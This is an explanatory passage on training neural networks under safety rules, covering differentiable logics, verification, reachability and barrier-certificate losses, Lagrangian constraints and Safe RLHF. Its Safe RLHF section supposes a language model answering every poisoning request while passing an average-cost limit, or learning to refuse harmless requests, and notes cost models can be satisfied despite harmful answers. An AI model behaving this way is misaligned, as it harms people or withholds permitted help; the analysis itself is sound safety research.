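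For this reason, advocates combine training with formal verification. Engineers train the network on the rule, then try to prove that the finished network obeys it. If the proof fails, they retrain and try again. Verification is the slower step, taking nearly nine days of computing in total in the 2026 experiments, compared with about three and a half for training.

### Translating "and" and "or"

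A rule is a logical statement, but $V$ has to be a number with a useful gradient. A differentiable logic translates the statement into such a number. Single comparisons are simple to translate. For example, "weak left scores higher than clear of conflict" becomes the score of "clear of conflict" minus the score of "weak left", which is positive when the statement is false.

Suppose that "clear of conflict" outscores "weak right" by 0.3 and "weak left" by 0.1, and ignore the strong turns. The actual rule requires at least one of the turns to outscore "clear of conflict", so it joins the two comparisons with "or". A stricter rule that required both turns to outscore it would join them with "and". The obvious translation into a loss takes the smaller violation for "or", which gives 0.1, and the larger one for "and", which gives 0.3.

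Taking the maximum of the violations as the loss is logically exact but trains poorly. If the loss is $\max(0.3,\,0.1)$, a small change to the 0.1 does not change the loss, so the comparison with the smaller violation gets no gradient. Gradient descent works only on the larger violation until the two are equal.

DL2 (Fischer et al., 2019), one of the first differentiable logics made for machine learning, avoids this by using sums and products. Its values are never negative, and zero means true. It can therefore represent "and" as a sum, which is zero only if every term is zero, and "or" as a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

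Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the 2026 proposal, replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations. For violations $a$ and $b$,

$$a\text{ and }b=\frac{1}{p}\ln\!\left(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\right),\qquad a\text{ or }b=-\frac{1}{p}\ln\!\left(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\right)$$

As $p$ grows, these approach the exact maximum and minimum.

| Translation | 0.3 "and" 0.1 | 0.3 "or" 0.1 | Gradient of "and" for the 0.3 and for the 0.1 |
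|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum and minimum | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 and 0 |
| DL2 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 1 and 1 |
| QLL, $p=1$ | 0.898 | −0.498 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| QLL, $p=5$ | 0.363 | 0.037 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

QLL gives the worse violation the most weight but still trains on the other. Its smoothing can also give the result the wrong sign. The value of −0.498 means "true" in QLL, yet "clear of conflict" still has the highest score and the rule is still broken. The smooth "or" can understate the violation by up to $(\ln m)/p$ for $m$ alternatives, which is 0.28 for the four turns of the real rule with $p=5$. This error has little effect on training, which continues below zero, but a negative loss is not evidence that the network obeys the rule. Flinkow and colleagues proved that the sign is reliable only for the exact maximum and minimum.

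Two older families of logic, fuzzy logics and signal temporal logic (STL), can also turn a rule into a loss. Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Product logic multiplies them for "and", so 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.63. Łukasiewicz logic uses $\max(x+y-1,\,0)$, which gives 0.6 for the same pair. For 0.4 and 0.5 it gives 0 with no gradient, so training gets no guidance when both conditions are far from true. STL describes behaviour over time, such as always staying five metres from a wall, and assigns each statement a positive or negative number for how firmly it holds. Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted its connectives for gradient-based training in 2020.

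They also proved that no connective $\circ$ for combining two real numbers can have all three of the following properties, each of which an engineer would want. It is idempotent if $a\circ a=a$, so that repeating a condition changes nothing. It is associative if the grouping of three conditions makes no difference. It is "shadow-lifting" if it is smooth and always increases when either number does, so that neither condition hides the other.

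A short argument shows why. Take two different numbers $a$ and $b$, and let $c=a\circ b$. If $\circ$ is associative and idempotent, then

$$a\circ c=a\circ(a\circ b)=(a\circ a)\circ b=a\circ b=c=c\circ c$$

So $a$ and $c$ give the same result when combined with $c$. For a strictly increasing operation, this is possible only if $a=c$. The same argument for $b$ gives $b=c$, so $a=b$, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

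Every logic therefore lacks some desirable property. The maximum lacks shadow-lifting. The STL version lacks associativity, so moving a bracket in a rule can change the loss. DL2 and QLL lack idempotence, so writing a condition twice doubles its loss in DL2 but adds only $(\ln 2)/p$ in QLL.

### What a verifier could prove

The 2026 experiments compared these logics on several rules. The most demanding was robustness on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The correct digit had to keep the highest score under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier had 30 seconds for each image. The figures are averages over five training runs.

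| Logic used in training | Accuracy | No violation found, search with the logic's own loss | No violation found, search with QLL loss | Proved robust | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6% | 92–95% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2–0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
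| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

QLL did best by a wide margin but lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for QLL and 22 for DL2. Since DL2 averaged 10.4%, a spread that large suggests that one of its runs did fairly well and the others proved almost nothing. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, QLL reached 23.2% on the same rule, while the other logics stayed at zero.

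A network trained and tested with the same fuzzy-logic loss can appear robust when it is not, which is a risk for anyone who tests without proofs. When the search for violations used each fuzzy logic's own loss, it found none for more than 90% of images, and the networks looked excellent. A search with the QLL loss found violations in nearly all of them. The fuzzy losses become flat in places, so a search that follows their gradient stops there without finding the violations.

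Some of QLL's lead over DL2 comes from how the two logics translate a single comparison. Another rule in the study required only that the correct class score above a fixed threshold. With no "and" or "or" in the rule, QLL and STL reduce to the same loss, and both led to proofs for 93.4% of MNIST images, compared with 24.2% for DL2. DL2's loss is zero as soon as a condition holds, so no gradient guides the search from an input that obeys the rule to a nearby one that breaks it. STL, like QLL, allows negative values, but it led to no proofs on the full robustness rule, so the choice of connective probably matters too. Flinkow and colleagues tried to separate the two effects but call their attempts inconclusive. They interpret the fuzzy logics' poor results as support for shadow-lifting, but product logic has that property for "and" and did no better than the rest.

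QLL did not give the best results on every rule. The best versions of QLL and STL scored nearly the same, 82.9% and 82.4%, on the rule against reporting two opposite faces of a die. QLL reached only 14.7% on a stricter rule that required the network to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. That result came from 68 test photographs and had a standard deviation of 10 points.

The rule closest to a safety requirement concerned the severity of errors. The network could confuse one garment with another, but when the picture showed clothing, its score for the correct class had to be higher than its score for any kind of footwear, and vice versa. A similar rule for road scenes might allow confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist but not with a lamp post. With QLL, the rule could be proved for up to 97.4% of test images, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and 28.4% for the best STL version. Accuracy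 was 84.4%, three points below a network trained without the rule.

All these networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, because verifying larger ones takes too long. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. The results are good evidence that how a rule is translated can determine whether training on it works, but we can infer little from them about networks the size of SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

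### A gliding drone

The 2025 study tested the approach on a controller, for which written rules are more natural than for images. ACAS Xu's training data are not public, so Flinkow and colleagues used a simulated glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The glider steers by shifting its centre of mass and should descend along a straight diagonal line. A small network receives six measurements of the glider's motion and position and outputs the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193.

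They wrote four rules for the network's output. If the glider is far above the line, the output must make it pitch down. If the glider is close to the line at a suitable angle, the output must stay in the middle of its range. If the glider is just above the line, moving fast and already pitching down quickly, the output must make it pitch up. The fourth rule limits how sharply the output may change between similar inputs. They trained separate networks for each rule, then searched for inputs that broke that rule.

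| Rule | Obeyed under attack, no rule in training | Obeyed under attack, DL2 | Prediction error with DL2, relative to no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above: pitch down | 34% | 98% | 1.8 times |
| Close to the line: stay in the middle | 0% | 95% | 2.9 times |
| Diving fast near the line: pitch up | 0% | 95% | 3.4 times |
| No sharp changes | 0% | 72% | 5.1 times |

A fuzzy logic did better than DL2 on the last rule, at 94%, but the prediction error rose sixfold, from 3% to about 18% of the controller's output range.

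The improvement in rule compliance is large, but the evidence for it is limited. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so they may rest on only 64 test cases. Nobody proved that these networks always satisfy the rules, and the MNIST results show how far a search with the training loss can overestimate success. Because the rules were trained into separate networks, it is unknown whether one controller could satisfy all four at once. The study measured how closely the outputs matched the desired ones, not how well the glider flew.

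### Penalising reachable danger

A rule about single outputs does little to constrain where a vehicle ends up after several steps, so some researchers base the loss on reachable sets. A reachable set contains every output or state that the network could produce from a given set of starting points. The loss measures how much this set overlaps with an unsafe set, and training reduces the overlap.

*Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) computes a network's reachable set of outputs exactly. The network uses the common activation function $\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. A layer of $n$ such units can split the reachable set into as many as $2^n$ flat-sided pieces. For each piece, a small optimisation problem gives a number $v$ that is greater than 1 exactly when the piece misses the unsafe set. The loss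 for the piece is $1-v$, and its gradient shows how to change the network to shrink the overlap.

The method worked on a network with ten hidden units and about 50 parameters. The trained network provably avoided the unsafe set, because the reachable set was exact. Its prediction error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127, partly because some of the correct answers in the training data lay inside the unsafe set. Training took five hours, compared with half a second without the constraint. Chung and colleagues attribute the slowness to the exponential number of pieces and expect better parallel code to help, since the graphics processor was 95–99% idle.

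An approximate reachable set takes less computation than an exact one, and can be used in its place if it errs on the large side. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, trained a neural network controller for a robot that moves and turns on a flat floor among obstacles. They divided the robot's possible states into box-shaped cells and used interval bounds, which are upper and lower limits on the network's output, to enclose everywhere the robot could be one step later. The loss penalises any overlap between these enclosures and the obstacles. The method further divides cells whose enclosures still overlap obstacles and leaves cells in open space large, which saves computing time. If some overlap remains at the end, its size is an upper limit on how far the robot can intrude into unsafe space, which an engineer can use, for example, to set a safety margin around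 each obstacle. The method requires an accurate model of how the robot moves.

Cameras make reachable sets much harder to compute, because nobody has a formula for the image a car's camera will capture from a given position. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the vehicle's state and ten numbers representing lighting, road texture and other variation. This let them bound how far a vehicle might drift from its lane over several steps, for every value of those ten numbers, and train the controller to keep the bounds small. They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft and a car in simulators, and on a one-tenth-scale car on a model street. The method gave stronger guarantees than three earlier methods, and the controllers drove about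 as well as the original ones.

The images were greyscale and measured 8 by 16 pixels. The guarantee also assumes that every real image lies within a fixed distance of one that the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues argue that this holds with enough data and a flexible enough generator, but they do not prove it, and they had 400 photographs of the model street. Sampling limits the guarantee further. They checked 2,000 starting positions, for which their formula subtracts about three percentage points at 95% confidence, so they could have guaranteed safety for only about 97% of starting positions even if all 2,000 had passed.

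Most of this work takes the vehicle's dynamics as known. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn the dynamics from data as well. They use conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to build intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability. The reachable set then has to cover the whole interval at every step. The resulting guarantees hold with a stated probability instead of with certainty. They tested the method in seven settings, including lane following, drone control and balancing a pole on a cart.

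### When zero loss is a proof

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) described a loss that proves safety when it reaches zero. With most of the losses so far, the search may have missed a violation even when the loss is zero.

Their method uses a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state of a system. Let $f(x)$ be the state that follows $x$. In its simplest form, the certificate must meet three conditions, for fixed levels $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$:

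$$\begin{aligned}B(x)&\le\gamma &&\text{for every starting state}\\ B(x)&\ge\eta &&\text{for every unsafe state}\\ B(x)\le\delta&\;\Rightarrow\;B\big(f(x)\big)\le\delta &&\text{for every state}\end{aligned}$$

The system starts at or below $\delta$ and never rises above it. All unsafe states are at $\eta$ or higher, so the system never reaches one.

A neural network can learn $B$, but checking the conditions at every state is normally impossible. Alavi and colleagues get round this for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the current state never lowers any part of the next one. Traffic is an example: in their model, extra cars on one stretch of motorway now never mean fewer cars somewhere else a moment later. They also build the network so that $B$ never falls when a state variable rises. If they divide the states into boxes, the value of $B$ anywhere in a box lies between its values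 at the lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and the highest corner $\overline{x}$. They therefore need to check only the corners:

$$L=\sum_{\text{start}}\big[B(\overline{x})-\gamma\big]_+^2+\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\eta-B(\underline{x})\big]_+^2+\sum_{B(\underline{x})\le\delta}\big[B(f(\overline{x}))-\delta\big]_+^2$$

Here $[z]_+$ means $\max(z,0)$. The sums run over the boxes that cover the starting states, the unsafe states and the states where $B$ might be at or below $\delta$. No term can be negative, so $L$ is zero only if every corner passes, and then every state in every box passes too. The controller, a second network, can train with $B$ on the same kind of loss.

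The method can handle far larger systems than the reachability losses can. The largest was a network of oscillators connected like a power grid, with 13,659 state variables. Certifying a controller for it took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator queries. A motorway model with 1,000 state variables took nine minutes and 151,001 queries. On both systems, two earlier methods that do not use monotonicity either failed to finish within 12 hours or ran out of memory.

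The training loss may never reach zero, and a failed attempt does not show that the system is unsafe. The number of boxes can also grow very large. A motorway model with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the conditions covered one step, so the larger examples use conditions that cover more steps. The proof applies to the simulator, so it covers the real system only as far as the simulator is accurate.

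The set of unsafe states must also include every state higher than an unsafe one. Overcrowded roads and drug overdoses meet this condition, but lane keeping does not, at least when the state is the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre, because a car can leave the lane on either side. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but all the systems they tested were already monotone.

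### Who checks the rule

Every method here takes the written rule as given, but a network can obey a rule and still be unsafe. For example, the ACAS Xu rule for close intruders accepts any of the four turns, including a turn towards the intruder. Bak and Tran followed both aircraft over time, which a rule about single advisories does not do, and found that an early ACAS Xu network was unsafe.

One rule in the experiments clearly misses its purpose. "Strong classification robustness" requires the correct class to score above a threshold, and networks trained on this rule were proved to satisfy it for 93.4% of digits and 99% of clothing images. Yet the rule does not prevent misclassification, as Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge, because another class may score higher still. A manager who saw only the name and the percentage would probably believe that the network almost never changes its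 answer.

Rules can also lose meaning when engineers adapt them to a method. For the glider, "above the line" means everything on one side of a diagonal, so the limit on its height depends on its horizontal position. The 2025 framework accepts only boxes with constant limits, so Flinkow and colleagues had to replace the originally proposed rules with ones that fit. A rule may also contradict the training data. The glider trained without rules matched the desired outputs closely, but it broke the rule for fast dives every time it was tested at randomly chosen inputs. Either the data contained few such dives, and the rule supplied missing knowledge, or the data contained them and contradicted the rule. In the second case, someone has to find out whether the rule or the data is wrong, because the scores alone don't show which.

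For a camera, the first difficulty is defining $P$. The rule SMIRK needs is roughly "for every image that shows a pedestrian within 50 metres, report a pedestrian", and nobody can describe that set of images as limits on pixel values. Engineers instead use small changes to labelled photographs, or a generator like the one Ma and colleagues trained, but both cover only some of the images the rule applies to.

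People can inspect a written rule. A pilot or an accident investigator can read the close-intruder rule and point out that it permits the wrong turn, but neither could find that flaw by reading a network's parameters or an exponent that makes some errors count more than others. However, using the same formula for training and verification removes a chance to catch mistakes. If the formula is wrong, the network learns the wrong behaviour and the verifier then proves that the network follows the formula. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the formula with the ways the whole system can hurt people.

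## Treating safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

Harm weights and rule terms are both penalties, so training can trade them against performance elsewhere. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed-weight penalty is the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement. For example, SMIRK has a limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. With a fixed weight $c$, training minimises the ordinary loss plus $c$ times the miss rate, and the 7% limit is not part of the calculation. With a constraint, training minimises the ordinary loss subject to a miss rate of at most 7%, so a network that misses 8% is inadmissible however good it is otherwise.

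### When no fixed weight works

Sometimes no penalty weight will give the same result as a constraint. Suppose that training could produce only three detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary loss | Miss rate | Total, $c=1$ | Total, $c=1.5$ | Total, $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 12% | 0.220 | 0.280 | 0.340 |
| Q | 0.20 | 6.5% | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.330 |
| R | 0.25 | 2% | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.290 |

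Q is the best detector that meets the 7% limit, but no value of $c$ gives it the lowest total. It beats P only if $c$ is above 1.82 and beats R only if $c$ is below 1.11. An engineer who tries different weights therefore gets either P, which is unsafe, or R, which is safer than required but performs worse than Q on everything else.

Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example, adapted from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\varepsilon$. Here $\cos x$ represents the ordinary loss and $\sin x$ represents the harm. As $x$ grows, the loss falls and the harm rises, so the best solution is the largest $x$ the limit allows, $x^*=\arcsin\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ this is $\pi/6$, or about 0.524, where the loss is 0.866.

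With a fixed weight, training minimises

$$P_c(x)=\cos x+c\,\sin x,\qquad P_c''(x)=-\cos x-c\,\sin x<0$$

The second derivative is negative, so the graph of $P_c$ is an arch and its lowest point is at one of its ends, where $P_c(0)=1$ and $P_c(\pi/2)=c$. Any weight below 1 therefore gives $x=\pi/2$, where the harm is 1, double the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x=0$, where there is no harm but the loss is at its maximum. At $c=1$ the two ends have the same value. The slope at $\pi/6$ is zero when $c\approx0.577$, but $\pi/6$ is then the maximum of $P_c$.

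If the loss and the constraint are both convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, a suitable weight exists. With neural networks they rarely are, and checking whether a weight exists for a particular network and limit would require solving the constrained problem first. The example proves that fixed weights can fail completely, but it doesn't establish how often they do in practice.

### A weight that adjusts itself

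The usual way to train under a constraint is to let the weight change. Write $f(\theta)$ for the ordinary loss, $g(\theta)$ for the quantity with a limit, and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=f(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(g(\theta)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\ge0$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(g(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)$$

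The first update raises the weight $\lambda$ while the network exceeds the limit and lowers it when the network is within the limit. The second is ordinary gradient descent with $\lambda$ as the weight. Suppose that SMIRK's detector starts with $\lambda=0$ and a multiplier step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 10. If it misses 12% of near pedestrians, five percentage points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises to $10\times0.05=0.5$. After more training it misses 9%, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.7. Once it misses only 6%, $\lambda$ falls to 0.6. With a step size of zero, $\lambda$ would never change, and the method would be a fixed penalty. A multiplier that keeps growing often means that no available network can meet the limit.

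Since the miss rate has no useful gradient, the network's update needs a smooth substitute. One option is to limit the average cross-entropy on near pedestrians. If the detector misses every pedestrian it gives a probability below 0.5, each miss has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.693$. Keeping the average below $0.07\times0.693\approx0.049$ therefore guarantees a miss rate of at most 7%. But this limit is much too strict, because a detector that gave every near pedestrian a probability of 0.9 would miss nobody, yet its average loss of 0.105 would exceed the limit.

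The multiplier also tends to overshoot. It accumulates past violations, so by the time the network reaches the limit, $\lambda$ is often too large and pushes the network well past it. Then $\lambda$ falls too far, and the cycle repeats. In the cosine example, plain updates never settle on the right answer because, at the correct multiplier, that answer is the top of the arch and gradient descent moves away from it. Instead, $x$ either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at an end.

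The cure is damping. With $v_t=g(\theta_t)-\varepsilon$ for the violation at step $t$, the multiplier's update becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda v_t+\kappa\,(v_t-v_{t-1})\big)$$

The new term responds to the trend. In the detector example with $\kappa=10$, the fall from 12% to 9% subtracts 0.3, so $\lambda$ drops from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of rising to 0.7. Control engineers call this a PI controller. It is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on the violation.

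In the cosine example, the squared penalty turns the top of the arch into a dip once its coefficient $\kappa$ exceeds $(1-\varepsilon^2)^{-3/2}$, which is about 1.5 for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.8$. Ramirez and colleagues used $\kappa=12$ and reached the right answer at every limit they tested. The engineer still has to choose $\kappa$, and the choice depends on the problem, but any sufficiently large value works here, whereas no fixed weight does.

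### Twenty weights against twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues also compared the methods on a small classification task, training a linear model on 400 artificial points split evenly between two classes. They required the model's average predicted probability for class 0 to be at least 70%, which conflicts with accuracy because only half the points belong to that class. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. The table shows some of the results.

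| Number used | Average probability, fixed weight | Accuracy, fixed weight | Average probability, Lagrangian | Accuracy, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Of the 20 fixed weights, 14 left the average far below the 70% target and six overshot it. The Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of its 20 step sizes, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. At the target, the Lagrangian method had 84% accuracy, while the closest fixed weight had 74%. A training run took 5.68 seconds with the Lagrangian method instead of 5.40, about 5% longer.

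This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but not that no suitable weight exists. Nearly all the successful multipliers settled at 1.83, and the grid included no weights between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search in that gap may well find a weight that works. Another limitation is that the accuracies were measured on the training data.

In their second experiment, they trained a network to read handwritten digits with at most half of its parameters active. They needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty weight that brought the active share within one percentage point of that limit, whereas earlier work had solved the same problem with a constraint in a single run. However, one of the first two runs left only 25% of the parameters active, and accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven. An engineer who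 only had to satisfy the limit could therefore have stopped at that early run.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue for constraints on grounds of accountability. Lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 can look like software tuning, even if it makes the detector miss more pedestrians, whereas raising a limit from 7% to 10% is a visible decision that a safety assessor can question. This visibility matters most in projects with no written criterion elsewhere. SMIRK's published thresholds provide much of the same accountability, even though the loss did not use them.

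### The defence of penalties

Many safety-related quantities have no natural threshold. A designer may want a car to brake smoothly but be unable to say how much jerk is unacceptable, and a penalty expresses that preference better than a constraint. Even at an official limit, the change in risk can be small. A detector that misses 7.1% of near pedestrians is hardly more dangerous than one that misses 6.9%. Ramirez and colleagues accept this argument and recommend penalties for soft preferences.

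Penalties are also simple because they give a single loss that works with standard software, optimisers and training schedules. Moderate tuning often produces an adequate model. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that, to save computation, researchers mostly used penalties instead of Lagrangian training for modern networks.

Constrained training can also be unstable, and damping doesn't remove every cause. The multiplier $\lambda$ responds to a violation estimated from a small batch of data. If one of SMIRK's batches contains ten nearby pedestrians, the measured miss rate can be 0%, 10% or 20%, but never 7%, so $\lambda$ reacts largely to chance. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but delays the response. Engineers expect an optimiser to work reliably without adjustment, and Ramirez and colleagues admit that constrained methods do not yet do so.

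A more serious problem is that a network can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. As in Byrd and Lipton's objection to harm weights, a large network may make no errors on its training data. The multiplier then falls to zero and the constraint stops influencing training, even if the network misses 15% of pedestrians in new data. Engineers could update the multiplier using held-out data, but those data would then affect training and could no longer serve as an independent test.

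Ramirez and colleagues reply that noisy batches and poor performance on new data are just as much a problem for penalties. That is fair, but it also means switching to constraints does not solve these problems.

Their criticism covers only penalties on the harm itself. They exempt the classical kind, which penalises only the amount by which the harm exceeds the limit. In the cosine example this gives

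$$\cos x+c\,\max(0,\;\sin x-\varepsilon)$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$, every fixed weight above $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ makes the right answer, $\pi/6$, the lowest point of the loss. Gradient descent can still miss it. With $c=2$, a run that starts above $x\approx1.11$ converges to $\pi/2$. *Constrained Deep Networks* also points out that penalties of this kind produce no gradient once the network meets the limit. When several requirements compete, training can therefore repair one violation and cause another, because no gradient opposes the change at the boundary. Even so, this is an alternative to the Lagrangian method, because the limit appears in the loss. The rule losses of differentiable logics such as DL2 belong to this family. They are zero when the rule holds, and part of the criticism does not apply to them.

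### What theory guarantees about new data

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out when a constraint that holds on training data will roughly hold on new data. They call a learning method successful if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a model that is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best possible loss and within $\tau$ of each limit on an average. They also allow pointwise constraints, which apply to individual cases, and require these to hold for all but a fraction $\tau$ of cases. The number of examples needed from each relevant population is

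$$N\ge C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. Learning without constraints has the same formula, so adding constraints does not make learning fundamentally harder in terms of data.

The formula has little practical use for a large network. A modern network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters, which is 7.5 million for SMIRK's detector. With a tolerance of one percentage point, $d/\tau^2$ is 75 billion examples, before multiplying by $C$. An independent test needs only about 2,500 pedestrians to measure a miss rate near 7% to within one point at 95% confidence. The theorem explains why constrained learning can work in principle, but a safety case would have to rely on the test.

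Solving the constrained problem exactly is normally infeasible for a neural network, so Chamon and Ribeiro also analysed the Lagrangian method. They assumed that the losses are convex in the network's output, that the network can approximate a wide range of functions, and that some network satisfies the limits with some margin. Under these assumptions, using an imperfect network reduces accuracy somewhat but does not loosen the constraints. The miss rate is not convex, so this result covers only smooth substitutes for it. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proved similar bounds for the augmented Lagrangian.

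Chamon and Ribeiro's guarantee of convergence requires training the network almost to completion before each change of the multipliers. That takes too much computation, so in practice engineers alternate between updating the network and updating the multipliers, and the guarantee no longer applies. Chamon and Ribeiro also did this, with one multiplier update per pass through the data, and report good results. In one experiment, a network predicted from census data whether people earned more than \$50,000 a year. Reversing a person's recorded gender changed about 8% of the network's predictions on test data when it was trained without a constraint, and fewer than 1% when it was trained with a pointwise constraint. Because each training example had its own multiplier, the multipliers also showed for which people the constraint was hardest to satisfy.

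None of these guarantees covers distribution shift, such as snow when the training images show only dry roads.

### A limit on average harm

The largest models trained with explicit safety constraints are language models. The standard way to make such a model helpful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a somewhat harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful.

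In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, people judge the two qualities separately. A reward model learns helpfulness and a cost model learns harmfulness. Training then maximises the average reward subject to a limit $b$ on the average cost, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises it:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(x,y)\big]\le b$$

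Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over both. Another term keeps the model close to its starting version. Each training step samples answers to a batch of prompts, averages their costs, and raises the multiplier if the average exceeds $b$.

A limit on an average allows harmless answers to compensate for harmful ones. Suppose that negative costs mean harmless, positive costs mean harmful, and the limit is zero. Of 1,000 prompts, 950 are everyday questions, whose answers have an average cost of −2. The other 50 ask for help with poisoning someone, and the model complies every time, at a cost of +10 each. The average is

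$$\frac{950\times(-2)+50\times10}{1000}=-1.4$$

The model stays comfortably within the limit even though it gives a harmful answer to every dangerous prompt. Lagrangian training would then lower the multiplier, giving harm less weight in later updates. If the model did exceed the limit, training could restore compliance by making everyday answers even more innocuous or by teaching the model to refuse harmless requests.

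Counting harmful answers instead of averaging scores helps only partly. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are about poisons and the model answers 80 of those harmfully, with no harmful answers elsewhere, its overall rate is 0.8%. That satisfies a 1% limit, even though the model fails on 80% of the poison prompts. Similarly, SMIRK's detector passed a test in which the construction worker accounted for most of the misses. Separate limits for each topic or type of pedestrian would catch both failures, if someone thought of the right groups.

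*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) changes Safe RLHF by splitting the prompts into two sets, one for choosing a candidate model and one for a separate safety test. If the data do not support enough confidence that the candidate meets the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found". This is useful to a safety engineer because ordinary training delivers a model whether or not it is acceptable. But the confidence covers only the random choice of data, so if the tested quantity is an average, the model in the example above still passes with high confidence.

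*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several directions researchers have since taken. A method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the mean, which makes it harder for harmless answers to offset harmful ones. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, however, went back to a fixed penalty, so specialists have not agreed that adaptive multipliers are better. The limit on average cost also remains in use, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) adopts it as the standard formulation.

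All these methods measure harm with a cost model, so a trained model can fully satisfy the constraint and still give answers that harm the people who read them.

### Limiting the probability of harm

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a limit to each decision. The user sets a maximum probability that an action is unsafe. The main model proposes several actions, and a second network, the safety classifier, labels each as safe or unsafe. The system chooses among the actions whose estimated probability of harm is below the user's limit. If there are none, it falls back on a default, such as maximum braking for a robot or an apology for a chatbot.

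The classifier makes mistakes, so the system estimates how far to trust it from a set of examples with known safety labels, the internal test data. Suppose that 10% of proposed actions are unsafe, and that the classifier approves 2% of the unsafe ones and 90% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved action is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.1}{0.02\times0.1+0.9\times0.9}\approx0.25\%$$

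The system may carry out approved actions if the limit is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

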